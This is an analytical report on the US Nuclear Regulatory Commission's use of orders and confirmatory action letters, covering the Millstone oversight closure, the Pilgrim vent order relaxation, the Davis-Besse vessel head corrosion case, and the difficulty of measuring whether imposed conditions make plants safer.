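By early 1999, NRC staff thought the order had achieved its purpose. In *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, Travers (1999) cited positive employee surveys, a substantial fall in allegations over the previous four to five months, and two week-long NRC evaluations. After about 20 months of oversight, Little Harbor said it would support an NRC decision to end its role. The commissioners approved the closure on March 9, 1999, more than 28 months after the order.

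The evidence of improvement was good, but two matters concerning the past treatment of employees were unresolved. The NRC had not yet decided what enforcement action to take over possible retaliation in 1997 against employees in the plant's valve program, and it expected to decide only after the commissioners had considered closing the order. The NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999) announced that in late January its chairman had appointed a judge to lead a review of the firing of Millstone employees in 1996, after the agency's Inspector General had questioned how the NRC handled complaints about those firings. Because both matters concerned past conduct, they didn't show that workers were still afraid in 1999. Still, the NRC would have had a stronger case for closing the order if it had first decided what to do about the valve program.

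The company also wanted to drop the 12-month ban on future work and keep Little Harbor for periodic assessments. NRC staff did not object, since the firm had been suitably critical and local people trusted it. That was sensible for Millstone, but it set an unhelpful precedent, because such a ban protects a consultant's independence only if the consultant expects it to be enforced.

### How the NRC lifts an order

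Orders can outlast the problems that led to them. Pilgrim's license, for example, made the plant subject to all NRC orders "now or hereafter in effect", according to the NRC's *Entergy Nuclear Operations, Inc. Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station Exemption*. An order that requires a single task leaves the licensee with nothing more to do once the task is finished, but a continuing duty with no end date, such as keeping certain equipment ready, can last for the life of the license unless the NRC lifts it.

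The NRC's manual distinguishes three ways of doing this. Suppose an order requires a licensee to install a system by June:

- The NRC **relaxes** the order if it accepts installation by December. It can also relax an order by reducing how often a licensee must test or report.
- It **withdraws** the requirement if it decides that the licensee need not install the system at all.
- It **rescinds** the requirement if it finds that the order rested on a mistake of fact or law, such as a misunderstanding of the equipment the plant already had.

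The NRC can do any of these on its own initiative. A licensee that asks for a change must show "good cause", for which the manual gives five main considerations:

- The plant would still have an acceptable level of quality and safety.
- The licensee has made reasonable efforts to comply and only needs more time.
- A new regulation now covers the subject.
- The requirement would not serve the order's underlying purpose in the circumstances, or is not needed to achieve it.
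- Something important has changed since the NRC issued the order, such as the technical evidence, the plant's operating plans or the supply of parts.

Staff can also consider other factors. If the original order was necessary for adequate protection, the licensee generally has to explain how the plant will stay adequately protected without the requirement. The offices that worked on the original order take part in the decision, and staff must record their reasons.

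A licensee may offer substitute measures to justify relaxing or withdrawing an order. The manual warns that these may not be legally binding, in which case the NRC would be replacing a requirement with a commitment. Staff are supposed to consider putting the measures into a revised order. They can also cancel the relaxation or withdrawal if the licensee doesn't carry them out.

### The Pilgrim vents

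In June 2013, the NRC ordered Pilgrim and similar reactors to have containment vents that would work during a severe accident. This followed a 2012 order on vents, issued after Fukushima. Entergy later decided to close Pilgrim by mid-2019. It proposed an alternative to the vents and asked the NRC to extend the deadline to late 2019, which would leave time to get the order lifted.

ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Staff Opposes Hearing on Fukushima Vents at Pilgrim* (2016) reported that NRC staff opposed a watchdog group's request for a hearing. The commissioners denied the request in April 2017 in CLI-17-06. The manual cites that decision for the principle that the NRC relaxes an order by using its inherent discretion not to enforce a term.

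On April 17, the NRC moved the deadline for the first phase of the work to December 31, 2019, seven months after the reactor's planned closing date of May 31. Formally, the NRC had relaxed the order, but in practice it had excused Pilgrim from installing the vents. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Grants Fukushima Exemptions at Pilgrim* (2017) reports that activists and lawmakers criticized the extension.

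After the reactor closed and Entergy removed its fuel, the NRC withdrew the order. Nieh reasoned in *Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station -Withdrawal of Order EA-13-109* that a vent could serve no purpose without a reactor core to protect. The NRC also withdrew the parts of another post-Fukushima order that dealt with cooling the core and protecting the containment.

The withdrawal was clearly right, but the extension is harder to defend. The NRC had treated the original 2012 vent order as necessary for adequate protection, which licensees must provide regardless of cost. That weakens the argument that new vents would have been poor value at a plant with two years left to run. A better argument would be that Pilgrim's other safety measures kept the risk acceptable until it closed.

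The decision also weakens the court's point in *Bellotti* that people could still get a hearing if the NRC proposed something that might make a plant less safe. Delaying a safety upgrade leaves a plant less safe than the NRC intended when it issued the order, yet Pilgrim's neighbors could not get a hearing on the delay.

The anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear reports in *NRC relaxes Fukushima orders for Pilgrim then asks staff for relaxation "criteria"* that the vote was 3–0 and that the commissioners asked staff to write criteria for relaxing orders. The five considerations in the manual probably came from that request.

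### Where this stage goes wrong

Vague completion tests are one weakness. The Millstone order on employee concerns required oversight until the company had corrected the problems "to the satisfaction of the NRC". That wording left unclear what would count as failure, and staff judged progress partly by success measures the company had set for itself. In October 1998, an NRC team checked eight unresolved issues and reported adequate progress on all of them. But it could not reach a firm conclusion on one, a plan to move some casework to the human resources department, because the company had made little progress on it. A test is probably too loose if reviewers can pass something they couldn't assess.

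The NRC can also mistake an operator's studies and promises for results. One sign of this is that reviews keep finding the same problem. Millstone's owner had repeatedly studied its handling of employee concerns since 1991, and its January 1996 review found that many of the problems remained because managers had not carried out earlier recommendations effectively. In 1997, the GAO reviewed the NRC's oversight of problem plants, including Millstone, Salem in New Jersey and Cooper in Nebraska. It found that the NRC had relied heavily on operators' assurances that they would make changes, and that conditions at the plants had worsened.

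Slipping dates are easier to spot, as long as someone compares the current deadline with the original one, because each request for more time may sound reasonable by itself. Beyond Nuclear lists several other reactors where licensees sought extra time or other relief from post-Fukushima orders, including FitzPatrick in New York, which got an extension from January 2017 to June 2018. The manual generally doesn't require NRC lawyers to review brief extensions, so a licensee could collect several without much scrutiny of the total delay.

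The opposite problem is a condition that nobody removes. Its original purpose may be gone, or the work may be finished but have no record of closure. The Inspector General's auditors, for example, struggled to find closing letters. Obsolete conditions waste effort and make it harder to see which ones still matter. The manual lets the NRC lift an order without waiting for a request, but it sets no schedule for reviewing old orders. The NRC could put a review date in each order. It did something similar at Millstone, where it promised in its cover letter to reconsider the need for outside oversight 12 to 24 months after the company put its plan into effect.

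## The Davis-Besse case from the 2001 shutdown dispute onward

Davis-Besse is a single reactor on Lake Erie, about 20 miles from Toledo, Ohio. In late 2001 the NRC came close to ordering the plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, to shut it down for an inspection, but then let it run for seven more weeks. When FirstEnergy inspected the reactor, it found that acid had eaten through six inches of steel. In a May 2004 report, the GAO called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The NRC later used most of its enforcement tools at this plant.

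### The August 2001 bulletin

Davis-Besse is a pressurized water reactor, in which a thick steel vessel holds the fuel and very hot water under high pressure. The vessel's lid, or head, was 18 feet across and weighed 80 tons. Dozens of metal tubes called nozzles passed through it and held the equipment that moves the control rods.

In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks around several nozzles. The NRC had known for years about cracks along the length of nozzles but considered them a minor concern. A crack around a nozzle is more dangerous because the nozzle can break off. The pressure would then eject it from the head, and coolant would escape through the hole.

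The NRC and the industry ranked the 69 pressurized water reactors in the US by susceptibility to cracking, based partly on how closely their operating time and temperature matched Oconee's. Five were already known to have cracks, and seven more, including Davis-Besse, were ranked highly susceptible.

On August 3, the NRC sent a bulletin asking the licensees of these 12 reactors for plans to inspect their nozzles by December 31. Licensees have to answer a bulletin, but the NRC can't use one to make them inspect anything. A licensee could instead explain why its reactor would keep meeting the rules until a later inspection.

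Only two reactors missed the December date. One was Unit 2 at the D.C. Cook plant, whose licensee proposed mid-January. The NRC agreed because that reactor had been idle for about a month in the fall. The other was Davis-Besse, where FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown it had scheduled for March 31, 2002.

### The draft order and the compromise

The NRC had good reason to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and three had the more dangerous kind of crack. FirstEnergy had not recently inspected every nozzle at Davis-Besse, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. The plant's technical specifications allowed no leakage through the vessel, so if FirstEnergy had confirmed a leak, it would have had 36 hours to shut down.

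But nobody could confirm a leak without shutting the reactor down. NRC staff therefore drafted an order that would have closed the reactor by December 31. They based it on section 2.202, which allows orders on the ground that a potentially hazardous condition might exist. On November 21, the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation sent the draft to the commissioners for their information.

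Near the end of the month, the NRC told FirstEnergy about the draft and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day, FirstEnergy made an offer that included three main measures:

- It would shut down by February 16 instead of March 31.
- It would lower the operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F, to slow the growth of any cracks.
- It would assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle broke off.

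The NRC accepted within days and dropped the order. One NRC official told the GAO that the measures were "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would hardly affect cracks over seven weeks. Staff did think the dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly. After approving the deal, they learned that FirstEnergy had planned to give the task to someone with other duties.

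The Davis-Besse deal was a poor bargain because the NRC gave up the timely inspection, the safety measure it had originally wanted, whereas in its later settlement with NIST it gave up a punishment.

### What the acid had done

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on February 16, 2002. On February 27 the company told the NRC it had found lengthwise cracks in three nozzles near the center of the head, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion*. NRC staff had predicted about that much cracking.

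Workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid deposits from the head, and on March 6 they discovered an unexpected cavity the size of a pineapple near one of the cracked nozzles. The head's carbon steel was gone there, leaving only the stainless steel lining, three-sixteenths of an inch thick, to hold back the coolant. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, puts the coolant's pressure at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The lining was not designed to hold that pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

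Operators dissolve boric acid in the coolant to help control the nuclear reaction. When a little hot coolant leaks out, the water usually flashes into steam and leaves dry crystals that don't harm steel. But the acid can stay wet, for example beneath a layer of old deposits. As the water slowly evaporates, the acid becomes more concentrated and much more corrosive. A 1987 industry study found that it could eat away up to four inches of steel a year.

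The leak that led to the cavity was very small. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, while the NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, 40 times as much. In its reply to a draft of the GAO report, the NRC (2004) argued that the leak alone had not caused the damage, because FirstEnergy had also left caked deposits on the head. The six similar reactors had leaked too, but their heads had not corroded.

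In May 2004, the NRC released a preliminary estimate that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months after February 16. It cautioned that the rates of cracking and corrosion were uncertain. If the low end was right, FirstEnergy's original plan to run until March 31 would have left a margin of about two weeks.

### The signs that the NRC missed

An NRC inspection team concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. The GAO found that inspectors at the plant had seen several signs of it:

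- **Leakage.** Until mid-1998, the reactor lost at most about 0.06 gallons a minute from unidentified sources. After FirstEnergy repaired a leaking valve in 1999, the rate was still 0.15 to 0.25.
- **Clogged coolers.** FirstEnergy had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the containment building. Between late 1998 and May 2001, it cleaned boric acid out of them 28 times.
- **Clogged filters.** Boric acid disabled the building's radiation monitors hundreds of times from 1998 to 2002. The filters also collected rust particles.
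- **Photographs.** A FirstEnergy official said he had shown an inspector pictures of rust-colored acid on the head in 2000. The inspector didn't remember them, but said that he wouldn't have thought them significant at the time.

The inspectors did not know that these signs could point to a corroding head. They also assumed that FirstEnergy understood the problem and would clean the head before restarting the reactor in 2000. FirstEnergy did not finish the cleaning, although its records indicated that it had.

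In 1999 the NRC cited FirstEnergy after boric acid corroded several bolts on a valve, and the company agreed to improve its corrosion program. Inspectors judged the completed and planned steps adequate, but they never went back to check that the company had carried out the planned ones. Staff had rarely found time to use the agency's procedure for inspecting such programs, and the agency dropped it in 2000.

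Davis-Besse's good reputation made this worse. From the start of the Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000 until the discovery, the plant received only green ratings, and the NRC gave less attention to plants it considered good performers. This is a reason to be cautious about the NRC's recent changes to the process, since nearly all reactors are now in its top category.

### The March 2002 letter and the two-year shutdown

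After the discovery, the NRC acted quickly. FirstEnergy sent it a list of commitments on March 12, 2002, and the NRC confirmed them in a CAL the next day. It revised the letter in May because FirstEnergy was considering a new head. Under the NRC's *Revised Confirmatory Action Letter* (2002), the company agreed to:

1. preserve the damaged parts for study
2. find the root cause and discuss it with the NRC
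3. check the rest of the reactor coolant system for similar damage
4. get NRC approval for any repair of the head, or make sure that a replacement met the rules
5. meet with the NRC to obtain approval before restarting
6. submit a plan and schedule for assessing how dangerous the damage had been

The fifth commitment was the most important, and it rested on a nonbinding letter. Taylor had told staff in the 1992 guidance not to rely on a CAL if they wanted binding control over a restart. The NRC still left the letter in place for almost two years without replacing it with an order.

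The letter worked, perhaps because FirstEnergy had little to gain from defying it. The company couldn't run a reactor with a hole in its vessel head, and the NRC had warned in the letter that it could still issue an order. But during the shutdown, NRC investigators were looking into possible wrongdoing at FirstEnergy. That kind of doubt about a company would now steer NRC staff toward an order instead of a letter.

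The NRC put the plant under a special oversight panel in May 2002, using the Manual Chapter 0350 process. The panel issued its restart checklist in August and updated it three times over the next year. The list addressed whether the equipment, safety programs, and company's management were adequate.

FirstEnergy bought an unused head from a canceled plant in Midland, Michigan, and replaced the plant's management. The company took longer to explain why nobody had noticed the corrosion. In its first analysis, it blamed managers for focusing on production and doing the minimum to satisfy the rules. In February 2003 the NRC found this analysis too narrow because the company had not looked hard enough at engineering and corporate support. The agency accepted a broader set of studies that July.

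On November 23, 2003, FirstEnergy told the NRC that the plant was ready to run, apart from a few well-defined jobs. The NRC had scheduled a restart meeting for December 18 but postponed it after equipment and operating problems emerged and two of its inspection teams raised further issues. In a company survey that November, about 17 percent of workers said managers cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality issues.

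The delay is good evidence that the panel process made a difference. FirstEnergy had misjudged its readiness, and the NRC kept the reactor shut for more than three months while the company dealt with the problems.

The shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, including $348 million for replacement electricity and $47 million for the new head. A routine refueling shutdown cost about $60 million.

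### The 2004 restart and confirmatory order

On March 8, 2004, the NRC closed the CAL, approved the restart and issued a confirmatory order, EA-03-214. FirstEnergy had consented to the order on February 26 and waived its right to a hearing, so the order took effect immediately. The documents are in the NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004).

The first of the order's two main terms required FirstEnergy to hire outside organizations to assess the plant's operations, engineering, corrective action program and safety culture every year for five years. The company had to give the NRC the assessors' names, qualifications and plans 90 days in advance, and send in the results, with any action plans needed, within 45 days of each assessment.

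Second, FirstEnergy had to shut down partway through the next operating cycle and examine the bare metal at the top and bottom of the vessel, along with the flanges of the control rod equipment. It had to report the results before restarting and telephone the NRC within 24 hours if it found a leak. The company had already promised to inspect the bottom of the vessel during this outage, so the order turned part of an existing commitment into a requirement.

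The NRC said it wanted outside assessments because FirstEnergy's own reviews had kept missing problems, including some that NRC inspectors found late in the shutdown. It left most of the company's long-term improvement plan as commitments, and asked FirstEnergy to write if it couldn't keep to the schedule or wanted to change the plan. This division was sensible because regular checks by people outside the company are easier to require in a license than good management.

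The checks were looser than at Millstone, though. The Davis-Besse order did not require NRC approval of the assessors, and it let FirstEnergy see their results first.

Some critics thought the plant should not restart at all. Six days before the approval, the advocacy group Public Citizen called on the NRC to revoke the plant's license (*NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy's License for Davis-Besse Reactor*, 2004). Faulty valves shut the plant down again one day after it restarted. Public Citizen's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Plant Shutdown* argued that the valves had probably been faulty since before 2002 and should have been on the NRC's list.

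The valve fault shows that a checklist can miss problems even after two years of inspections. It is weaker evidence that the NRC should have revoked the license, because this time FirstEnergy found the fault and shut the reactor down, which it had failed to do with the leaks in 2000.

The NRC continued extra inspections through 2009 and reviewed 20 independent assessments, which is consistent with assessing four subjects a year for five years. Its staff later concluded that FirstEnergy had met the order's terms, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

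### Fines and prosecutions

On April 21, 2005, after the restart, the NRC proposed fining FirstEnergy $5.45 million, the largest single fine it had ever proposed (NRC, *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations*, 2005). The amounts below are from the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005).

| Violation | Grade | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor with a leak through the pressure boundary from May 2000 to February 2002 | Red | $5,000,000 |
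| Willfully keeping false records about cleaning and inspecting the head | Level I | $110,000 |
| Willfully restarting in 2000 without finding and fixing the cause of the deposits | Level II | $110,000 |
| Willfully failing to follow the corrosion control procedure | Level II | $110,000 |
| Willfully giving the NRC incomplete and inaccurate answers to the 2001 bulletin | Level I | $120,000 |

The NRC gave FirstEnergy no credit for finding or correcting the four willful violations, but the legal cap on each fine limited the total for those violations to $450,000.

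Almost all of the total was for the leak, which the NRC could have fined by the day, up to about $75 million for the whole period. The NRC chose $5 million partly because FirstEnergy had already lost so much money in the shutdown. It also said its fines are meant to deter violations, not to punish.

In January 2006, FirstEnergy reached an agreement with the Justice Department to pay $28 million and avoid criminal prosecution, as reported in the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). The company had 60 days to pay and had to cooperate in the prosecution of three former employees. It also admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the reactor running past December 31, 2001. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* adds that the company could not pass the cost on to its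 customers.

The NRC also issued orders against four people, three of them former managers, for giving it inaccurate and incomplete information about the head. David Geisen's five-year ban, which a licensing board later lifted, arose from the same events.

The two fines came to about $33 million, or roughly 5 percent of the cost of the shutdown. As at Peach Bottom, the months without power sales hurt the company far more than any penalty. But the fines showed other licensees, as a shutdown alone would not have, that deceiving the NRC could lead to criminal charges.

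In July 2005, the NRC settled a separate case about employee protection at Davis-Besse. In *EA-04-224*, the NRC agreed not to issue a notice of violation if FirstEnergy carried out a confirmatory order. The company promised to train contractors at all its nuclear plants in how to maintain a workplace where people feel free to raise safety concerns.

### The risk numbers behind the delay

The NRC's technical defense of the seven-week delay was that an accident in that time was very unlikely. The GAO report sets out the agency's calculation:

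| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance per year that a nozzle would break off and cause a loss-of-coolant accident | 1 in 50 |
| Chance that such an accident would damage the core | 1 in 370 |
| Added chance of core damage per year of operation | 1 in 18,500 |
| Added chance of core damage over seven weeks | 1 in 200,000 |

The third figure is the product of the first two. Scaling it down to seven weeks actually gives about 1 in 140,000, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

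NRC guidance for license changes generally rules out an increase in risk of more than 1 in 100,000 per year. The GAO compared this limit with the annual rate of 1 in 18,500, which is more than five times as high. The NRC replied that it had never considered letting the reactor run for a year. Averaged over a full year, the seven weeks of extra risk came to about 1 in 200,000, which was within the range the guidance allows after further analysis.

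The NRC was right that a short exposure adds less risk than a long one, but its estimate for Davis-Besse still looks high compared with another of its guidelines. The GAO noted that under the NRC's guidance for requests to relax technical specifications, an added probability of more than 1 in 2 million is unacceptable. The Davis-Besse estimate was ten times that limit. NRC officials answered that the situation was temporary and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants.

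The plant's normal estimated risk of core damage was between 1 in 25,000 and about 1 in 15,000 per year. By the NRC's estimate, the suspect nozzles roughly doubled that risk while the reactor kept running.

The calculation also left out corrosion, which was a bigger problem. Three engineering professors hired by the GAO as consultants thought NRC staff should have anticipated it. French plants had already dealt with boric acid corrosion, and NRC staff had recognized in a 1994 internal memo that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head. They didn't consider this urgent because some analyses suggested that the damage would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength.

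The consultants also criticized the NRC for not estimating the uncertainty in its result, which they thought was large enough to make the result of questionable value. The NRC replied that any risk assessment assumes accurate information from the licensee, and that staff had understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head. That is a fair defense of the people who did the calculation, but this dependence on the licensee's information is also a reason not to rely on the result when the licensee has a large financial interest in the answer.

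NRC officials disagreed about how much the estimate had influenced the decision. One favored the shutdown order because he thought the data on cracks were too poor for a good estimate. Another ignored the estimate when he recommended accepting FirstEnergy's offer. Others said they had relied on it heavily.

### Why the NRC did not issue the order

The NRC's Inspector General investigated the decision and reported the findings on December 30, 2002. Nine days later, the agency's chairman replied for the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He accepted part of one of the five findings and rejected the rest as "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

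They disagreed first about why the staff had agreed to delay the shutdown. The Inspector General concluded that the staff had done so largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of shutting down early. Meserve answered that the staff had agreed only after the relevant experts unanimously found no significant safety concern. The GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute either account.

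They also disagreed about how much evidence the NRC needed. The Inspector General found that the agency had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant. The director of the reactor office had told investigators that he never intended to issue the order because he lacked a regulatory basis for it, even though the NRC's lawyers had agreed to the draft. Meserve wrote that no senior staff member remembered the director raising such doubts, and that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. The GAO agreed with the Inspector General and described a "Catch-22" in which the NRC needed proof to shut the reactor but could get that proof only by shutting it.

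To be sure of closing the reactor by December 31, the NRC would have needed an immediately effective order, but even that requires only "adequate evidence". The leaks at all six similar reactors, together with the FirstEnergy manager's admission, would probably have been enough. If the director really thought he had no basis for an order, he was probably asking his staff for more evidence than NRC rules required.

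The choice of deadline also weakened the NRC's position. According to the Inspector General, staff had picked December 31 because it gave licensees five months to arrange an inspection, not because of any scientific analysis. They then struggled to explain why that date was safer than January 1. The discussion moved from whether FirstEnergy could show its reactor was safe to whether the NRC could show that a few more weeks of operation would be dangerous.

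Meserve's best argument was that the criticism relied on hindsight. When staff were deciding whether a nozzle might break off, they did not know about the cavity, and the later inspection confirmed their predictions about the cracks. The NRC also pointed out in 2004 that a December shutdown would have revealed the same corrosion, so the delay didn't create the hole. It did expose the public to seven more weeks of risk from a badly weakened reactor.

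FirstEnergy's false statements explain part of the failure. The NRC said in 2005 that it would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the leak. But staff had written the draft order because they suspected a leak, and they dropped it in return for measures that did little to resolve that suspicion.

The NRC also set up a lessons-learned task force, which reported in September 2002. The task force found that the agency, FirstEnergy and the industry had failed to learn from earlier problems at other plants. It also found that accurate answers to the bulletin might have led the NRC to discover the damage a few months sooner. It did not examine the shutdown decision in detail because the Inspector General was already doing so. The task force made 51 recommendations, many about inspections and training. By the GAO's count, the NRC had completed 21 of them by March 2004 and had set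 no completion date for seven.

The GAO wanted two further changes. One was a method for the NRC to routinely assess safety culture at every plant, so that it could spot a decline early. The NRC refused, arguing that such assessments were subjective and would draw it into managing its licensees. Yet two months earlier it had ordered five years of outside safety culture assessments at Davis-Besse, a plant that had already failed.

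The other was specific guidance on when to shut a plant, including how good the evidence must be. The NRC thought its existing rules covered most situations and wanted to leave unusual ones to its senior managers. The Davis-Besse delay was one of those unusual cases, and the NRC did not give FirstEnergy its written reasons until a year after the decision. Meserve accepted that staff should have written them down sooner.

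## Judging whether imposed conditions make plants safer

FirstEnergy's compliance with its 2004 order doesn't prove that the order made Davis-Besse safer. New managers, a new vessel head and the memory of an expensive shutdown might have made the plant just as safe without the order.

Researchers would have to compare plants under imposed conditions with similar plants that had none to isolate the effect of the conditions. Nobody seems to have published such a study of NRC orders or confirmatory action letters. The closest research covers related questions, such as how plants respond to new rules, and much of it is decades old.

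### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The NRC imposes conditions on plants with bad recent records. A bad record usually reflects some bad luck as well as bad management, and the luck tends not to last. So these plants will look better on average a few years later even if the NRC does nothing, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose a country has 100 equally safe reactors. Each year, chance alone decides whether a reactor has two safety problems (a good year) or six (a bad year). The odds are even, so the average is four. The regulator imposes conditions on every reactor that has two bad years in a row, which is about 25 of them.

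| Invented reactors, all picked after two bad years | Problems in the two years before | Average problems in the two years after |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 12 | 8 |
| Conditions that do nothing | 12 | 8 |
| Conditions that prevent a quarter of problems | 12 | 6 |

Conditions that do nothing appear to cut problems by a third, and conditions that actually cut problems by a quarter appear to cut them by half. The regulator can tell the real effect from the apparent one only if it also tracks reactors that had two bad years but no conditions imposed. A real regulator rarely has that comparison group, because it can't leave a dangerous plant alone just to run an experiment.

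The same effect could explain some of the NRC's apparent successes. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) reviewed the first full years of the Reactor Oversight Process, 2001 to 2005. During that time, 79 of the 103 operating plants were under increased oversight at some point, usually at the lowest level. Most of those plants did not have enough further problems to need a higher level.

Serious findings were rare at all plants, which makes that result less encouraging. Inspectors issued only 98 findings above green in the five years, or about one per plant. If these had fallen at random, any given plant would have had about an 83 percent chance of having none the next year.

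The five plants that reached the highest level of oversight are more informative, because their problems affected whole programs and were less likely to be bad luck. One stayed at that level for about two years. Inspectors told GAO they waited to see whether a repair kept working before they reduced oversight. Five plants are too few for statistical conclusions, though, and the NRC had no new cases for 2025.

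Accidents would be the most direct measure of safety, but they are too rare to use. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear incidents and accidents, put the rate at 0.002 to 0.003 events per plant per year. At that rate, researchers who followed 30 plants for ten years each would expect to see less than one event in total. They could not detect the effect of imposed conditions even if those conditions had halved the risk.

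### Problem counts depend on how hard people look

Researchers can count smaller problems instead, such as violations. But the NRC often sends more inspectors to a plant when it imposes conditions, and more inspectors find more violations.

The D.C. Cook plant in Michigan is a good example, described in David Lochbaum's study of long shutdowns, *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope* (2006). Lochbaum was an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety. In the three years before both reactors shut down in September 1997, the NRC recorded less than one violation every two weeks. In the first months of the shutdown, it recorded nearly one every other day, most of which had existed for years. The count fell in early 1998, then jumped to 58 in the second quarter after public pressure led the NRC to look again at specific problems.

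Violation counts would wrongly suggest that the NRC's intervention made Cook much more dangerous. They can also make a plant look safer than it is if inspectors relax once it has a good reputation, as they did at Davis-Besse.

*The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein 1989) used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to estimate how often plants broke rules between inspections. It began with a Poisson model, a standard tool for counting random events, then allowed for violations that inspectors missed and violations that lasted from one inspection to the next.

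The correction matters because inspectors record only the violations they notice. If two plants each commit 20 violations, and inspectors catch 80 percent at one and 40 percent at the other, they will record 16 and 8. Feinstein also studied how detection rates varied among inspectors, and how undetected violations related to "abnormal occurrences", the NRC's term for events that matter for public health or safety. The study didn't cover orders, but researchers could use the same method to ask whether a plant's true violation rate falls after an order.

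Self-reported events raise a similar problem. Bizet (2017), a researcher at Mines ParisTech in France, found that local monitoring of nuclear plants made operators follow reporting rules more closely but did not affect how much care they took over safety. A rise in reported events after the NRC imposes conditions could therefore reflect better reporting rather than worse safety.

Evaluators should also adjust accident counts for the time a reactor ran, because an idle reactor can't have most kinds of operating accident.

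### Plants that followed a rule to the letter

The most relevant study of how plants respond to imposed safety measures is *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* (Marcus, 1988). After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required newly licensed plants to set up a group of five full-time safety engineers, mainly to learn from safety incidents there and at similar plants. The group had to work at the plant but report to someone off-site who wasn't responsible for producing power.

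Marcus and a research team compared plants' technical specifications with the NRC's standard ones and conducted 80 interviews at 13 plants in 1982. Six of the plants had received their licenses after the accident and had to comply. The other seven did not have to, but some made changes anyway.

Marcus classified five plants as "rule-bound" because they did little more than the NRC expected, and eight as "autonomous" because they adapted the idea to their own circumstances. The team checked these labels with NRC officials and plant staff.

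| Average per plant | Rule-bound (5 plants) | Autonomous (8 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported events, 1981 | 92.6 | 49.4 |
| Reported events, 1982 | 109.2 | 45.3 |
| Events caused by human error, 1982 | 34.0 | 11.1 |
| Significant events, 1982 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

The interviews suggest a reason for the gap. At two rule-bound plants, the safety engineers worked in a temporary building in the parking lot and needed visitors' badges to enter the plant. One plant manager pointed to a huge stack of their recommendations and held his fingers a quarter of an inch apart to show how many the plant had acted on. Two autonomous plants set up similar groups voluntarily, and staff there said managers promptly carried out the engineers' recommendations.

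Marcus concluded that poor performers were caught in a vicious cycle in which a bad record left managers with little freedom, so they followed rules mechanically, which kept the record bad. The number of events in 1981 correctly predicted the approach of 11 of the 13 plants. The rule-bound plants still had 20 to 25 more human-error events in 1982 after Marcus adjusted for various combinations of earlier events, age, size, profits and debt.

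Regression to the mean doesn't easily explain this result. It should have narrowed the gap between the two groups from 1981 to 1982, but the gap widened. Other explanations remain possible:

- **Existing differences.** The NRC had changed its definition of human-error events, so Marcus could not compare the 1982 figures with 1981. The rule-bound plants may already have had three times as many.
- **Timing.** The interviews behind the labels took place during the same year as the events they were supposed to explain.
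- **Reporting.** The rule-bound plants were newer on average, and newer plants may have faced stricter reporting rules.
- **Severity.** The difference in significant events was small enough to be chance.

The study also examined a general rule, not a penalty for a violation. It is weak evidence that strict conditions make plants worse, but it does show how a plant can satisfy a requirement without benefiting from it, since plants that kept their five engineers in the parking lot would have passed an inspection that only counted them.

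This complicates the NRC's advice to its staff to write terms that inspectors can easily check. A regulator could let the licensee design the remedy but require evidence that it works, such as the share of safety recommendations that managers carry out. The NRC did something like this with the recovery plan at Peach Bottom. Giving a weak plant more freedom without such a check would be risky, and Marcus's data can't show that it would make the plant safer.

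### How often troubled reactors relapsed

Lochbaum counted 51 shutdowns of at least a year between 1966 and 2005, at 41 of the 130 power reactors licensed in the US. Four followed serious damage and 11 were to replace or repair major parts. The other 36 were "safety restoration" outages, in which the owner had to fix problems that had built up across the plant.

Ten reactors had two long shutdowns, but for eight of them the first was for damage or major parts. Repeat shutdowns were much less common after safety restoration outages. According to the dates in Lochbaum's list, 34 reactors had at least one such outage, and 33 of them had restarted by September 2006. Only two of the 33 had another: Davis-Besse, 15 years after its first restart, and Sequoyah Unit 1 in Tennessee, a little over four years after its first.

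The relapse rate is about 6 percent, but this low figure makes the results look better than they were, because the list mostly leaves out reactors that never restarted, such as Millstone Unit 1. The list also doesn't separate reactors under orders from those under letters or less formal NRC pressure.

Sequoyah Unit 1 was one of the two reactors that relapsed, despite tough oversight. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, refused to bring in an outside company to check its repairs before the 1988 restart. The NRC sent its own team, which found more than 60 problems in a single system, and the owner had to do much more work. Lochbaum ranks this among the NRC's three best performances in all 51 shutdowns.

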